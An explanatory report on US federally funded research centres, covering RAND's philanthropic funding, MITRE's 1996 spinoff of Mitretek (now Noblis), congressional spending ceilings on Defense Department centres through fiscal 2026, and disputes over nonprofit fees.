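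In 2023, about a year before the letter, RAND's spokesperson told Politico that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis. He also said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". The timing of the grants doesn't prove that they changed any conclusion. Open Philanthropy may have chosen RAND because Matheny and his colleagues already shared its concerns. But rules that protect each report's conclusions don't stop a funder from influencing policy by paying for more work on the questions it cares about and for more people who take them seriously.

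The federal conflict rules don't fit this case well either. They define biased ground rules in terms of government contracts, not regulations for an industry. Impaired objectivity comes closer, but it concerns an organization's performance of contract work, and much of the dispute was about advice to Congress and the White House. The money also went to RAND, the operator, rather than to one of its four centers. Instruction 5000.77 normally keeps operators from working for profit-making companies, but a philanthropic funder is not a profit-making company, even if its main donor has invested in an AI developer.

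In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million, again for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025). He divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China and a fund for policy research. Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

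If the same researchers also work on a center's AI projects, its sponsor has reason to ask who else pays them and for what, and the FAR's duty of full disclosure gives it grounds to do so. But a policy that screens only for stocks, second jobs and family ties could easily miss this other funding.

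## Why did MITRE split off Mitretek, and did separating the work last?

MITRE went much further than RAND in separating its centers from its other business. In January 1996 it transferred its non-aviation civilian work and 750 employees to an independent nonprofit called Mitretek Systems. The two organizations are still separate, but the division of work did not last. By 1998 MITRE was running a center for the Internal Revenue Service. Mitretek, now called Noblis, bids against companies for Navy contracts.

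### How MITRE came to have so much civilian work

In 1959, a year after MITRE was founded, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave it its second contract, to work on air traffic control, which used much of the same technology as air defense. MITRE began working on NASA's mission control centers in 1966, and in 1968 its board amended its charter to allow work outside the federal government. That year a ceiling on all its defense work also replaced the one on its Air Force work, which gave it more reason to look for customers outside defense.

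In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird urged his department's research centers to take on more civilian projects, partly because Congress wanted defense technology to help solve domestic problems. He did not intend to cut the centers' defense funding in exchange. By 1975, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, nondefense work took up 37 percent of professional hours at MITRE and 46 percent at RAND.

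The policy then reversed. The ceilings had not kept up with inflation, and centers with outside customers had coped better than those without. But critics accused the centers with outside customers of "poaching" on other organizations' territory. In 1976 three of the four congressional committees that oversaw the centers' budgets and ceilings voted for cuts, even though the overall defense budget was growing. That June, Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, sent Congress a plan to restrict the centers.

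The plan put MITRE's defense work on command, control and communications in a separate center in Bedford, Massachusetts, which could work only for the Defense Department. The rest of MITRE's work was to move to its office in McLean, Virginia, which could keep its civilian customers. RAND had to divide its work similarly, while Aerospace had to give up all its outside work. Congress accepted the plan, and the department carried out most of it, although MITRE's work for the Defense Communications Agency stayed in McLean.

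Currie's office acknowledged in its report that centers without outside work had suffered problems with efficiency and morale as defense research budgets fell. It still recommended that the systems engineering centers adjust their staffs to the defense budget rather than look for other customers. MITRE avoided the full effect because the restriction on outside work applied to only one of its divisions.

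### Why an internal division was no longer enough

MITRE's civilian business kept growing behind this internal barrier. By the late 1980s it was helping design a computer system for the Securities and Exchange Commission and upgrade medical information systems at the National Institutes of Health, according to Halasz's *MITRE Corporation*, a company history. Engineering firms complained that they could do MITRE's work for less, and that MITRE paid no taxes and did not have to bid. They also resented its power to review their proposals to the government and monitor their work.

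MITRE's aviation work became a separate federally funded research center in 1990, sponsored by the FAA, but much of its other civilian work was in divisions without that status. The professional services industry told the 1995 Defense Science Board task force that divisions like these "posture themselves as de facto FFRDCs" to get contracts without competition. If so, a division could benefit from its parent's reputation without a sponsoring agreement or a five-year review. In 1994 a Senate committee had called the arrangement "an ambiguous legal, regulatory, organizational, and financial situation" and told the Pentagon to report on it.

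In October 1994 MITRE laid off 300 of its 5,500 employees as the department's centers faced a $100 million cut. This gave MITRE a stronger financial reason to expand its civilian work just as Congress was becoming more suspicious of it.

In April 1995 the task force set out three ways to deal with the centers:

| Option | How it would work | Main attraction | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the centers to core work | The department defines core work more tightly, outsiders review how it uses the centers, and operators take other work only in the national interest | Preserves the special relationship | May not satisfy the critics |
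| Allow a separate competing arm | The operator keeps its center and bids for other work through a clearly separate division | Less pressure to get work without competition | Sponsors and industry may trust the center less |
| Abolish the category at the Defense Department | All the work is open to competition, under contracts of up to 15 years with a decision on renewal every five | Highest public trust | Could destroy relationships built up over decades |

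The task force easily agreed to limit the laboratories and study centers to core work. It doubted that many companies would want to bid for that work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Aerospace and MITRE were harder to decide on because their work resembled what companies already did, they accounted for 58 percent of the department's spending on its centers, and they were the focus of the controversy.

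The members who at first wanted to open both to competition thought that only this could restore trust in how the department awarded the work. The task force chose core work for these two as well because it judged that the other options risked too much for what they offered. It based this judgment on testimony from sponsors, centers and companies rather than on a comparison of how well each did the work.

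The task force thought the pressure to diversify came partly from the ceilings, and that restricting outside work would succeed only if Congress removed them. The centers got the restriction, but Congress kept a ceiling.

### The core-work policy

Under the Defense Department's new policy, a task was core work only if it fit the center's purpose, mission, capabilities and core competencies and required the center's special relationship with its sponsor. Sponsors were to identify any other work their centers did and move it out, so that other organizations could compete for it.

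The policy changed little inside the centers. In February 1996 the department reported that sponsors had found $43 million of noncore work, about 4 percent of the centers' funding, according to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a statement to a House subcommittee that March. GAO also found that the new lists of core competencies differed little from the old descriptions of the centers' work. It doubted that the second test could settle many disputes, because the need for a special relationship is usually a matter of degree. For example, any research sponsor wants objective work, but it may be hard to show that a particular job needs the degree of objectivity expected of a center.

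A companion rule on operators' work outside their centers affected MITRE more. The department's plan allowed such work only if the sponsor approved it, it was in the national interest, and it created no real or potential conflict of interest. The 1995 task force had not said how to judge the national interest, so sponsors had wide discretion to refuse. MITRE's civilian divisions now needed approval from a military sponsor that had little to gain from their work.

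### How the split worked

MITRE first proposed to put the work into an affiliate, which would have been close to the task force's idea of a separate competing arm. The department refused, and MITRE's trustees decided on a fully separate company. The agreed terms went well beyond a firewall:

- Mitretek had its own trustees and officers, and no staff in common with MITRE.
- Neither company could subcontract work to the other, so that employees on defense projects, and what they had learned there, would not pass to Mitretek.
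- The department wanted any division of assets and liabilities to be legally justified and open to audit.

Mitretek started with a $70 million backlog of contracts, according to *Mitre spinoff targets broader client base*, a February 1996 Nextgov news report. Its projects included the FBI's automated fingerprint identification system and information technology for the General Services Administration, the Postal Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs. MITRE kept its two centers, one for the Defense Department and one for the FAA. MITRE's new president, Victor DeMarines, said it would no longer work for other nonmilitary agencies or private companies.

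Mitretek was a nonprofit but not an FFRDC, so the limits on defense centers did not apply to it. It still planned to operate much like one, negotiating contracts directly with agencies, as MITRE had, rather than competing against commercial companies. It also planned to create a subsidiary by the end of the year to do similar work for private organizations and help support Mitretek's operations. Mitretek said the subsidiary would follow strict policies to avoid conflicts of interest.

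Barry Horowitz, Mitretek's president, argued that the company needed more varied work to attract and keep talented staff, and that the quality of its work for the government would otherwise suffer. He did not expect the company to grow much beyond its initial size, so he was presenting diversification mainly as a way to maintain skills. His argument was plausible, since the Pentagon's 1976 report had found morale problems at centers that did not diversify. But he also had an interest in making it, because his company's business depended on diversifying.

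Rival firms were skeptical. They said MITRE had at times received contracts without competition for work that an ordinary systems integrator, a company that assembles and connects computer systems, could easily have done. Ken Johnson, a senior vice president at the integrator Cordant, accepted that the Defense Department and the FAA needed an unbiased adviser, but he did not think most other agencies did, so he saw little advantage in hiring Mitretek over a company.

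The split resolved the department's worry that MITRE's outside business could distract it or create conflicts, but it did not answer Johnson's objection. Companies wanted a chance to bid for the civilian work, and Mitretek still hoped to get that work without competition. Mitretek also had a weaker case for this than MITRE because, as the 1995 task force noted, similar organizations without center status were not exempt from competition. Agencies had to justify each direct award or open the work to bids.

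### Whether the Pentagon ordered it

GAO gave two different accounts in 1996 of who was responsible for the split. In a March statement, it said the Defense Department "required" MITRE to spin off a separate corporation. In a fuller report in August, it said MITRE's board decided to do so after the department rejected an affiliate. The department had suggested clarifications to a draft of the August report, which may explain the change.

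The under secretary, Paul Kaminski, supported the later version. In a speech to MITRE employees that October, which the Pentagon published as Kaminski (1996), *DoD-Sponsored FFRDCs*, he said the department had set the core-work policy and "firm new rules" for outside activities but had not specifically mandated the split. He said the decision was "in the end" MITRE's. He expected the change to focus MITRE on its centers and to "neutralize concerns" that it used their status to gain an unfair advantage over companies.

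Kaminski had a reason to play down the department's role in front of employees who had just been through a difficult reorganization. But his account fits the more detailed GAO report and is probably right about the formal decision. In practice, the department made a split likely without ordering one, because its refusal to allow an affiliate left MITRE with few choices. MITRE could abandon the work, seek approval for it under the strict new rules, or let it go to another organization.

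The concerns did not go away as Kaminski had hoped. About a year after the split, Washington Technology reported that Gordon England's panel, in its draft, still named MITRE among the centers whose work it wanted to narrow.

### MITRE's return to civilian agencies

DeMarines's promise to stay out of other civilian agencies lasted about two years. In 1998, according to MITRE's *Our Story*, the company's account of its history, it formed a center to support the Internal Revenue Service and other parts of the Treasury. Three more followed:

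| Year | Center | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service |
| 2009 | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| 2012 | Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| 2014 | National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology |

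MITRE still runs all four, along with its defense and aviation centers. The Department of Veterans Affairs' information technology projects had gone to Mitretek in 1996, but the department became a co-sponsor of the Treasury's center in 2008. MITRE's *R&D Centers* now lists the Commerce Department as a co-sponsor too.

MITRE's workforce recovered as well. It grew from 3,500 employees in 1997 to 5,300 by 2003, almost as many as before the 1994 layoffs. Washington Technology's *2003 Top 100* (2003) listed the Internal Revenue Service among MITRE's main customers. In fiscal 2024, MITRE's five civilian centers accounted for about 40 percent of the federally funded research spending at its six centers. In 1975, 37 percent of its professional hours went to nondefense work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that MITRE is again about as diversified as it was before the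 Pentagon first tried to restrict it.

MITRE's civilian work has more formal controls now than in the early 1990s, when much of it was in divisions without a sponsor. Each of its present civilian centers has a sponsoring agreement. These agreements make it clearer who is responsible for the work, but they also give MITRE the right to receive it without competition. Cordant's Johnson had thought most civilian agencies did not need that arrangement.

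MITRE has also renewed its ties with private companies. In 2019 it launched a nonprofit foundation, MITRE Engenuity, to work with the private sector on industrywide cyber defense problems, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *mitre corporation*. In 2020 it managed a coalition of health organizations and technology firms that responded to COVID-19. Neither venture necessarily conflicts with the ban on competing for federal contracts, since MITRE can collaborate with companies without bidding against them. But these ventures bring MITRE closer to the private sector than DeMarines had said it would go, and any company that paid for such work could give MITRE the kind of interest that the 1996 split was supposed to remove.

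### What Noblis competes for

Mitretek changed its name to Noblis in 2007. It is still a nonprofit, but it has dropped the policy of not competing with companies. Noblis tells agencies that they can hire it through standing contracts and government purchasing schedules.

The largest contract is with the FAA, which in December 2024 awarded Noblis up to $709 million for engineering support. The award notice, *Air Traffic Engineering and Program Support (ATEPS) II* (2024), describes the contract as unrestricted, meaning that the agency did not reserve it for small businesses. The FAA therefore now uses both halves of the old MITRE, with MITRE operating its center and Noblis working as an ordinary contractor.

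Noblis MSD, part of the same group of companies, works for the Navy. In June 2026 it won a five-year contract worth up to $309 million to engineer networks and related systems for the fleet, beating eight other bidders, according to Noblis (2026). Earlier that year it kept an $81 million order to support Navy destroyers after a rival that had bid $78 million protested. GAO accepted the Navy's judgment that Noblis's technical strengths and past performance justified the higher price (Bloomberg Government, *Noblis to Proceed With $81 Million Navy Destroyer Support Order*, 2026).

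In 2025 Noblis MSD unsuccessfully protested the Navy's award of an engineering contract worth nearly $103 million to another company, Solute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Solute Retains $103 Million Navy Engineering Support Contract* (2025). Both protests show a practical difference between Noblis and MITRE, because companies can rarely challenge work that an agency assigns directly to a center.

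These contracts show that a company descended from a center's operator can win large engineering jobs in open competition, which supports the industry's argument that much of this work does not need special status. But the contracts don't show how much of its business Noblis wins this way, or whether competition gets agencies better or cheaper work. None of them involves the most sensitive role of a systems engineering center, advising the government on rival contractors' designs, so they are weak evidence for opening that role to competition.

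### What the split achieved

The corporate separation improved on the internal division of 1976 because, after 1996, information that suppliers gave MITRE for defense work could not reach Mitretek through shared trustees, staff or subcontracts. That matters more now that Noblis competes for Navy contracts. If Noblis were still part of MITRE, its rivals would have good reason to withhold their designs from MITRE's defense center.

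The split was much less successful at limiting MITRE itself. There was still demand for MITRE's help, and MITRE still had its own reasons to diversify. The Pentagon could restrict what MITRE did outside its centers, but it did not control whether the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security wanted a center. The rules for FFRDCs also gave MITRE an easy way back into civilian work, because they treat work inside a center as legitimate almost by definition.

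The Aerospace Corporation responded to the same pressures by trying to stop being a federally funded research center. The Los Angeles Times reported that a merger with SAIC would have made Aerospace compete for public work but freed it from justifying its funding to Congress. Kaminski told MITRE's employees that the Air Force might then put Aerospace's tasks out to bid in "bite-sized pieces", which he thought could discourage the deal. The merger fell through, so no one learned how well a systems engineering center would survive such a change.

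### Two centers that went commercial

Two older centers left the federally funded category and entered the commercial market. One was the System Development Corporation, the nonprofit that RAND spun off in 1957. It grew to many times RAND's size and at one point employed about 90 percent of the country's computer programmers. It later went commercial, and because its skills were useful to many customers, it did not need a permanent sponsor to survive.

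The Research Analysis Corporation had less choice. In the early 1970s the Army said it would no longer support the corporation as a center and offered to bring part of its staff into the government. The Army could not force the corporation to hand over its staff, and the corporation instead sold itself to General Research Corporation, a private company. The Army then had to set up its own Concepts Analysis Agency to do the work.

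## How does Congress cap the Defense Department's centers, and what do the caps do?

A center that gives up its federally funded status also escapes a limit on how much work it may do for the Pentagon. At various times since 1961, Congress or the Defense Department has put a ceiling on some or all of the department's centers. The ceiling is a numerical limit, unlike the rules on competition and conflicts of interest, which leave a lot to the sponsor's judgment. It can stop a center from taking a job that fits its mission, even if the customer can pay for it. For fiscal 2026, Congress set the ceiling at about $2.9 billion.

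### From one company to the whole department

The first ceiling covered only the Aerospace Corporation, then about a year old. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee decided that Aerospace's salaries and overhead were too high and its hiring plans too large. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the committee cut the company's funding and set a ceiling that could rise only with the committee's consent. It also complained that nonprofit contractors were growing while the government's own military and civilian payroll was not shrinking to match. The office thought it unrealistic to expect staff cuts while the space program was expanding so quickly.

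In 1964 Congress capped total funding for the centers because it was concerned about their growth, but enforcement began only in 1967. By then the number of defense centers had fallen from 43 to 20, so the cap can't explain most of that decline. It may have limited the size of the centers that remained.

Control later moved back and forth between Congress and the Pentagon:

| Period | Who set the ceiling | What it covered |
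|---|---|---|
| 1961 | House Appropriations Committee | Funding for Aerospace |
| 1964, enforced from 1967 | Congress | Total funds for the centers |
| Before fiscal 1991 | Each center's sponsor | Defense work at that center |
| Fiscal 1991 and 1992 | Congress | Each center separately |
| Fiscal 1993 | The Pentagon's research director | Each center separately |
| Fiscal 1994 and 1995 | Congress, with the research director dividing the total | All defense centers together |
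| Fiscal 2026 | Congress, with a lower limit for study centers | Costs of professional technical staff |

In many years between 1995 and 2026, Congress capped staff-years of technical effort instead of dollars. A staff-year is one technical employee's working year.

A ceiling is a weak restraint when a sponsor sets it for its own center, because the sponsor is limiting its own demand. Congress has the most control when it sets a separate limit for each center, but it must then judge how much work ten different organizations should do. A single total still limits the overall size of the system but lets the Pentagon decide how much work each center does.

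The committee's complaints in 1961 were about cost and size, but the Office of Technology Assessment offers a more general reason for a ceiling. In most purchases, the government sets a minimum standard of quality and takes the lowest bid. When it uses a center, it looks for the best quality and no rival bid holds down the price, so it needs a limit on spending. The office notes that large companies similarly buy many goods as cheaply as they can but pay whatever it takes for a good lawyer or architect.

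This is a good argument for some limit on spending, but the ceiling applies to a year's total rather than to each project, so a center could overcharge for every study and still stay under it. The ceiling forces the department to decide which projects matter most, but the department needs audits and cost controls to find out whether each price is fair.

### How the Pentagon divides the total

A ceiling permits the department to use the centers but does not provide the money. In 1995 the defense centers got less than a tenth of their funding from their own budget lines and most of the rest from the budgets of the defense programs they worked on. An office that wanted to use a center it did not sponsor had to find the money in its own budget and then persuade the sponsor to assign the work.

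Suppose an Army office has $2 million for a radar study and wants Lincoln Laboratory to do it. If Lincoln's sponsor has already committed all of the laboratory's share of the ceiling, the office has to wait, persuade the sponsor to drop another project, or spend the money elsewhere. A tight ceiling therefore gives sponsors considerable power over other offices in the department.

In fiscal 1995 Anita Jones, the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering, divided Congress's total among the centers. The appropriations act restricted spending on the centers until the defense committees received a figure for each one, and the defense authorization act required staff estimates within 30 days. Jones sent the committees both sets of figures in October 1994, less than three weeks into the fiscal year.

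| Center or operator | Share of the ceiling, in millions | Estimated technical staff | Dollars per technical employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's defense center | $373.8 | 2,161 | $173,000 |
| Aerospace | $335.0 | 1,893 | $177,000 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | $274.0 | 926 | $296,000 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | $100.1 | 508 | $197,000 |
| RAND's three defense centers | $67.0 | 322 | $208,000 |
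| Center for Naval Analyses | $45.9 | 229 | $200,000 |
| Software Engineering Institute | $29.6 | 162 | $183,000 |
| Logistics Management Institute | $27.2 | 146 | $187,000 |
| All ten centers | $1,252.7 | 6,347 | $197,000 |

The amount per technical employee is the center's share of the ceiling divided by its estimated technical staff. It is much higher than a salary because the money also had to pay for support staff, equipment and overhead.

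Some centers did better than others when the 1995 ceiling was divided. Lincoln's share was almost the same as the roughly $275 million it had received from the Defense Department in fiscal 1994. Aerospace's share was about 8 percent below the $363 million it had received, and MITRE's was about 17 percent below its $450 million. The comparison is rough because the 1994 figures are rounded funding totals rather than limits, and MITRE's may include work outside the ceiling. Still, the pattern fits the controversy of the time, which was mostly about the two systems engineering centers, Aerospace and MITRE.

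### Why a cap on money differs from a cap on people

Lincoln had two-thirds more money per technical employee than Aerospace, probably because Lincoln is a laboratory. Slightly fewer than 800 of Lincoln's 2,300 employees were principal technical staff, while almost two-thirds of Aerospace's employees were scientists and engineers. There was a similar difference within the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose laboratory had about $233,000 per technical employee and whose study center had $183,000.

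These differences affect which centers lose most when Congress tightens a cap. At the 1995 averages, a $30 million cut would have meant about 170 fewer technical employees at Aerospace but only about 100 fewer at Lincoln. A cut of 100 staff-years would have reduced Aerospace's budget by about $18 million and Lincoln's by about $30 million.

A cap on spending also gives a center a reason to use less expensive staff and delay buying equipment, while a cap on staff-years alone gives it a reason to get more from each one by hiring senior people and giving them more support, even if the total cost rises. A cap on staff-years needs a rule for consultants and subcontractors, or a center could get around it by hiring outside help.

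Inflation widens the difference between a dollar ceiling and a limit on staff-years over time. If a center's costs rise by 5 percent a year and Congress leaves a dollar ceiling unchanged, after five years the same money will pay for about 22 percent fewer staff. Congress can thus shrink the centers without voting for a cut. A limit on staff-years would keep the amount of work steady but would not control its cost.

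In 1995, the Software Engineering Institute had both a staff limit and a funding limit. Congress allowed it 250 full-time-equivalent technical staff, a restriction no other defense center had, but the Pentagon expected the institute's $29.6 million share of the overall ceiling to pay for only 162. Work for agencies outside the department made up less than 4 percent of the institute's business, so it could not have filled the gap. Removing the staff limit alone would therefore not have let the institute grow that year.

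### The fiscal 2026 cap

The fiscal 2026 cap combines features of both kinds. In section 8026 of the bill that became that year's defense appropriations act, Congress limited the department to $2,886,300,000 for the centers' "professional technical staff-related costs", of which no more than $461,300,000 could go to the study and analysis centers. Because the limit is in dollars, it pays for less staff time as salaries rise. But it applies only to technical staff costs, not to a center's total spending.

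The study centers' maximum is 16 percent of the total, about the same as their share in fiscal 1995. This separate limit prevents the department from expanding policy studies at the expense of engineering and laboratory work. Otherwise, the section lets the department decide how to divide the money among the centers. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) puts the whole act at $839.2 billion, so the cap is only about a third of 1 percent of it.

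The ceiling is more than twice the 1995 figure in dollars, but consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the real increase is much smaller. The two figures also cover different spending, since the older ceiling applied to all the department's money at the centers and the newer one has several exemptions.

The cap does not apply to staff-years funded through the National Intelligence Program or the Military Intelligence Program, the two main budgets for US intelligence. The exemption could make a large difference at some centers. In 1995, one of the three parts of MITRE's defense center worked for the intelligence agencies, and three of the nine divisions at the Institute for Defense Analyses supported the National Security Agency.

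Money not appropriated in that year's act is also exempt from the cap, whereas a restriction on fees in the same section applies to funds the department has "from any source". If Congress provided extra money in a separate law, the department could spend some of it at the centers without counting it toward the cap. Work that a civilian agency pays for from its own budget doesn't count either, and didn't in the 1990s.

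These exemptions help explain why the centers' spending can exceed the cap. In fiscal 2024 the ten defense centers spent $4.8 billion of federal research money, about two-thirds more than the ceiling for 2026. Intelligence work, projects for other agencies and equipment purchases could account for the difference, so it is not evidence that the department broke the limit.

How the cap treats equipment would matter especially to a frontier AI developer, which may spend far more on computing than on staff. If the department did not count computing as a staff-related cost, a cap like this one would limit how much of the developer's researchers' time the department could buy, but not how large a model those researchers could train.

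Congress still tracks staffing as well as spending. The section required the department to report, with its fiscal 2027 budget request, how many staff-years it planned to give each center under each program and what they would cost. Those figures let the committees see whether a higher ceiling would pay for more work or only for higher costs.

The act that set the year's final ceiling became law on February 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), four months into the fiscal year and after two lapses in funding. Stopgap funding laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the centers still had a limit in the meantime. But sponsors had to plan the first third of the year without knowing whether the new ceiling would be higher or lower.

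### The ban on new defense centers

The same section of the act barred the department from using its funds to establish a new center, whether as a new organization, as a separate center at an organization that already ran one, or as a nonprofit membership corporation made up of existing centers and other nonprofits.

The ban on adding a center at an existing operator would have blocked the two centers RAND added in 1984. Without the ban, the department could have given a trusted operator another center with its own mission. An existing center can still take on a new subject, under the usual rules about its mission.

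The ban is in a yearly spending act, so Congress has to keep renewing it. A similar one was already in force in 1995. If Congress dropped the ban, the older 60-day notice requirement would still apply. The ban doesn't cover civilian departments, which is why the government could keep adding centers.

The section does not mention university affiliated research centers, so the Defense Department can still create them. They too can receive work from their sponsors without competition, although the Congressional Research Service says the department chooses each center through a competitive process. In fiscal 2023, federal agencies committed from $355,000 to $963 million to individual centers.

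Central oversight of these university centers is lighter. The part of the department that sponsors a university center handles both policy and contract oversight itself, whereas a federally funded center needs its primary sponsor's approval for each project. If a tight cap pushes work from federally funded centers to university ones, spending at the capped centers will fall, but the amount of work awarded without competition may not.

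### Whether the caps do what Congress wants

Some evidence suggests that the ceilings kept centers smaller than they would otherwise have been. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that the ceiling was below demand and limited how much work program managers could give the centers. Aerospace's defense funding fell by 19 percent after inflation between 1990 and 1994, while military space budgets were stable, so the Air Force probably wasn't cutting Aerospace's work simply because it had fewer satellites to buy. RAND's Project Air Force also shrank, from about 140 professional staff-years in a typical year of the 1980s to 116 in fiscal 1993. The ceiling is a less convincing explanation there, because the end of the Cold War may also have reduced the Air Force's need for studies.

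Demand above the ceiling doesn't prove that the ceiling is too low. Some offices want a center because no one else can do the work as well, and others because it is quick and easy to use. A ceiling can lead sponsors to reject requests based on convenience, but it can just as easily lead them to reject a valuable project from an office with little influence. Finding out which happens more often would require examining the rejected requests.

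The benefit to private companies is also uncertain. An office that can't use a center might hire a company, but it might also give the work to government staff or a university center, or drop the project. In 1976 the defense study centers did about $40 million of work, around 15 percent of the department's spending on studies and analyses. Even a complete ban would have added only modestly to other organizations' work, though it could have mattered much more to a few firms that specialized in the same subjects.

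The most common criticism of the ceilings is that they pushed centers into other markets. The Pentagon's 1976 report and the Defense Science Board's 1995 task force both made this criticism. A ceiling on defense money doesn't restrict civilian work, so a center with idle engineers has a reason to look for civilian clients. In the mid-1990s, as its defense funding fell, Aerospace offered its expertise in space and environmental technology to other agencies.

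But the ceilings were only one reason the centers diversified. MITRE began its aviation work before Congress had set any ceiling. RAND had perhaps 900 people involved in Air Force work in 1963 and only about 400 in 1973, largely because the Air Force had become dissatisfied with it. The Defense Department itself encouraged diversification in 1969. The Office of Technology Assessment contradicts itself about that decision, saying in one place that the department did not intend to reduce its funding of the centers and in another that it expected to. If the second account is right, centers had reason to diversify even without a ceiling from Congress.

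The Defense Science Board had wanted to go further in February 1976. It called the congressional ceilings outdated and inefficient, judged the centers' work good and their salaries reasonable, and concluded that no more controls were necessary. The board's findings on quality are relevant, but good work at the current size is not evidence that a center should be free to grow. The board also advised the Pentagon, so it was more likely to share the view of the offices that wanted the work than that of Congress or competing firms.

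The same year's Pentagon report made the stronger complaint that abrupt funding cuts, especially late in the fiscal year, had led to layoffs, hurt morale and made it harder for centers to find and keep good staff. A long-term relationship with a sponsor is supposed to prevent those problems. Congress could reduce the problems by setting ceilings several years ahead and adjusting them for inflation, which would still restrain the centers' growth. But the appropriations committees would then give up some of the control they get from setting a new limit every year.

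## What did the disputes over fees, spending and executive pay show?

Congress's ceilings limit how much the Defense Department spends at its centers, but not what the centers do with the money. Disputes about that go back to 1961, when a House committee objected to Aerospace's salaries. In the 1990s auditors found that MITRE and Aerospace had spent their fees and other corporate funds on parties, company cars and first-class flights. The department replied that none of this broke the rules. It was probably right, because the rules barely specified what a center could spend its fee on. Those sums were small. Pay involved much more money, and the dispute was over whether a center's staff should earn what civil servants earn or what private industry pays.

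### Why a nonprofit gets a fee

A center normally works under a contract that repays its costs, and any fee is paid on top of those costs. For a company, the fee is profit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, so critics have long asked why it needs a fee.

The usual justification for the fee is that the government doesn't reimburse every cost, and reimburses others late. It refuses to cover charitable contributions, airfare above the coach rate, interest on loans and an employee's personal use of a company car, among other things. It pays for equipment through depreciation, so a center that buys a $2 million test machine with a five-year life must pay the full price now and recovers only $400,000 a year. The center also has to pay its staff before the government pays its bills. A company could sell shares to raise the money, but a nonprofit has to borrow or use its fee. Several defense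 centers also used the fee for research they chose themselves.

According to GAO, Defense Department rules in 1995 required contracting officers to decide first whether a center should receive a fee at all. They had to consider its retained earnings, equipment plans, cash needs and contingencies, and any unreimbursed costs that were "ordinary and necessary", a phrase no rule defined. The officers then applied the weighted guidelines, a formula for setting companies' profits that accounts for risk and capital. In a May 1995 study, the department concluded that this formula normally produced a larger fee than a center could show it needed, and that some officers had awarded unneeded fees.

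Suppose a center does $100 million of reimbursable work and gets a fee of 4.5 percent, about MITRE's rate in fiscal 1994. It spends $3 million of the fee on its own research. The table compares that arrangement with one in which the government reimburses the research as an ordinary cost, in millions of dollars:

| | Research paid from the fee | Research reimbursed as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursed costs | 100.0 | 103.0 |
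| Fee for research | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fee for equipment and cash needs | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fee for costs the government refuses | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total fee | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Government's total bill | 104.5 | 104.5 |

The fee falls by two-thirds, but the government saves no money. It does gain control, because auditors can now check the research spending against the FAR's cost rules.

Much the same happened at MITRE. In fiscal 1994 the Army and the Air Force paid it $17.8 million in fees, including $12.4 million for research, according to GAO. The next year they reimbursed the research through overhead, and the fees dropped to $5.7 million. The part of the fee that was not for research had been $5.4 million the year before, so it did not shrink.

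Aerospace wanted to keep paying for research from its fee. It argued that reimbursement would weaken its trustees' responsibility for the program, and that Air Force managers with immediate problems might not pay for long-term work. The second concern is reasonable. By Aerospace's own estimate, this research had increased the life of sensors on military weather satellites by 50 percent. The Air Force thought the research would be more useful if the two coordinated more closely on choosing projects. The dispute was about who should choose the projects, since the cost would be much the same either way.

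Fees varied between operators. These are GAO's figures for fiscal 1994, with the percentages calculated from them:

| Operator | Costs, in millions | Fee, in millions | Fee as share of costs | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's defense center | $379.9 | $17.9 | 4.7% | Equipment and facilities |
| Aerospace | $370.2 | $15.5 | 4.2% | Research |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | $107.2 | $4.6 | 4.3% | Contingencies |
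| RAND's three defense centers | $65.4 | $3.9 | 6.0% | Equipment and facilities |
| Center for Naval Analyses | $49.6 | $2.5 | 5.0% | Equipment and facilities |
| Logistics Management Institute | $33.9 | $1.5 | 4.4% | Working capital |
| Lincoln Laboratory | $273.1 | None | | |
| Software Engineering Institute | $20.0 | None | | |

The two centers without a fee belong to universities, which may find it easier to cover such gaps from their own resources.

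The figures on how centers used their fees are less reliable than the totals. According to Defense Department data, MITRE spent 35 percent of its fee, or about $6.3 million, on research, which was half of what the military services had included in the fee for that purpose. GAO published both figures within two weeks of each other and did not reconcile them. MITRE combined its fee spending for different customers in the same accounts, and it could decide how to use the fee once it was paid.

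### From the Hardy investigation to the 1992 Senate report

In 1964 and 1965 a House subcommittee led by Representative Porter Hardy investigated Aerospace's fee, buildings, moves and employee benefits. It heard four days of testimony in May 1965 and issued its findings that August. The House Armed Services Committee published the testimony as *The Aerospace Corporation* (1965) and the findings as *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control* (1965).

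When a nonprofit spends its fee on a building, the problem lasts longer than with a trip or a dinner, because the nonprofit then owns property that taxpayers paid for. Under Aerospace's charter, the government would get the company's remaining assets only if the company dissolved. The investigation led to a law requiring approval of property purchases.

The subcommittee also questioned paying for research out of the fee. According to GAO, the subcommittee noted that some of Aerospace's research would normally be a reimbursable expense, so the government could reimburse all of the research. The Defense Department's study recommended the same thing 30 years later.

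In 1969 GAO accepted that nonprofits had some necessary expenses that the government would not reimburse, but it wanted official guidance with examples. GAO was still writing about the problem in 1982, when it estimated that government-sponsored nonprofits had received $30 million in fees in fiscal 1979. Opponents of the fees considered these organizations quasi-governmental because agencies had organized them to support the agencies' missions.

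On July 8, 1992, a Senate subcommittee published *Inadequate Federal Oversight of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. The report found that agencies paid different fees, calculated them by different formulas and justified them in different ways. Without a government-wide standard, it was hard to judge whether any of the fees were reasonable.

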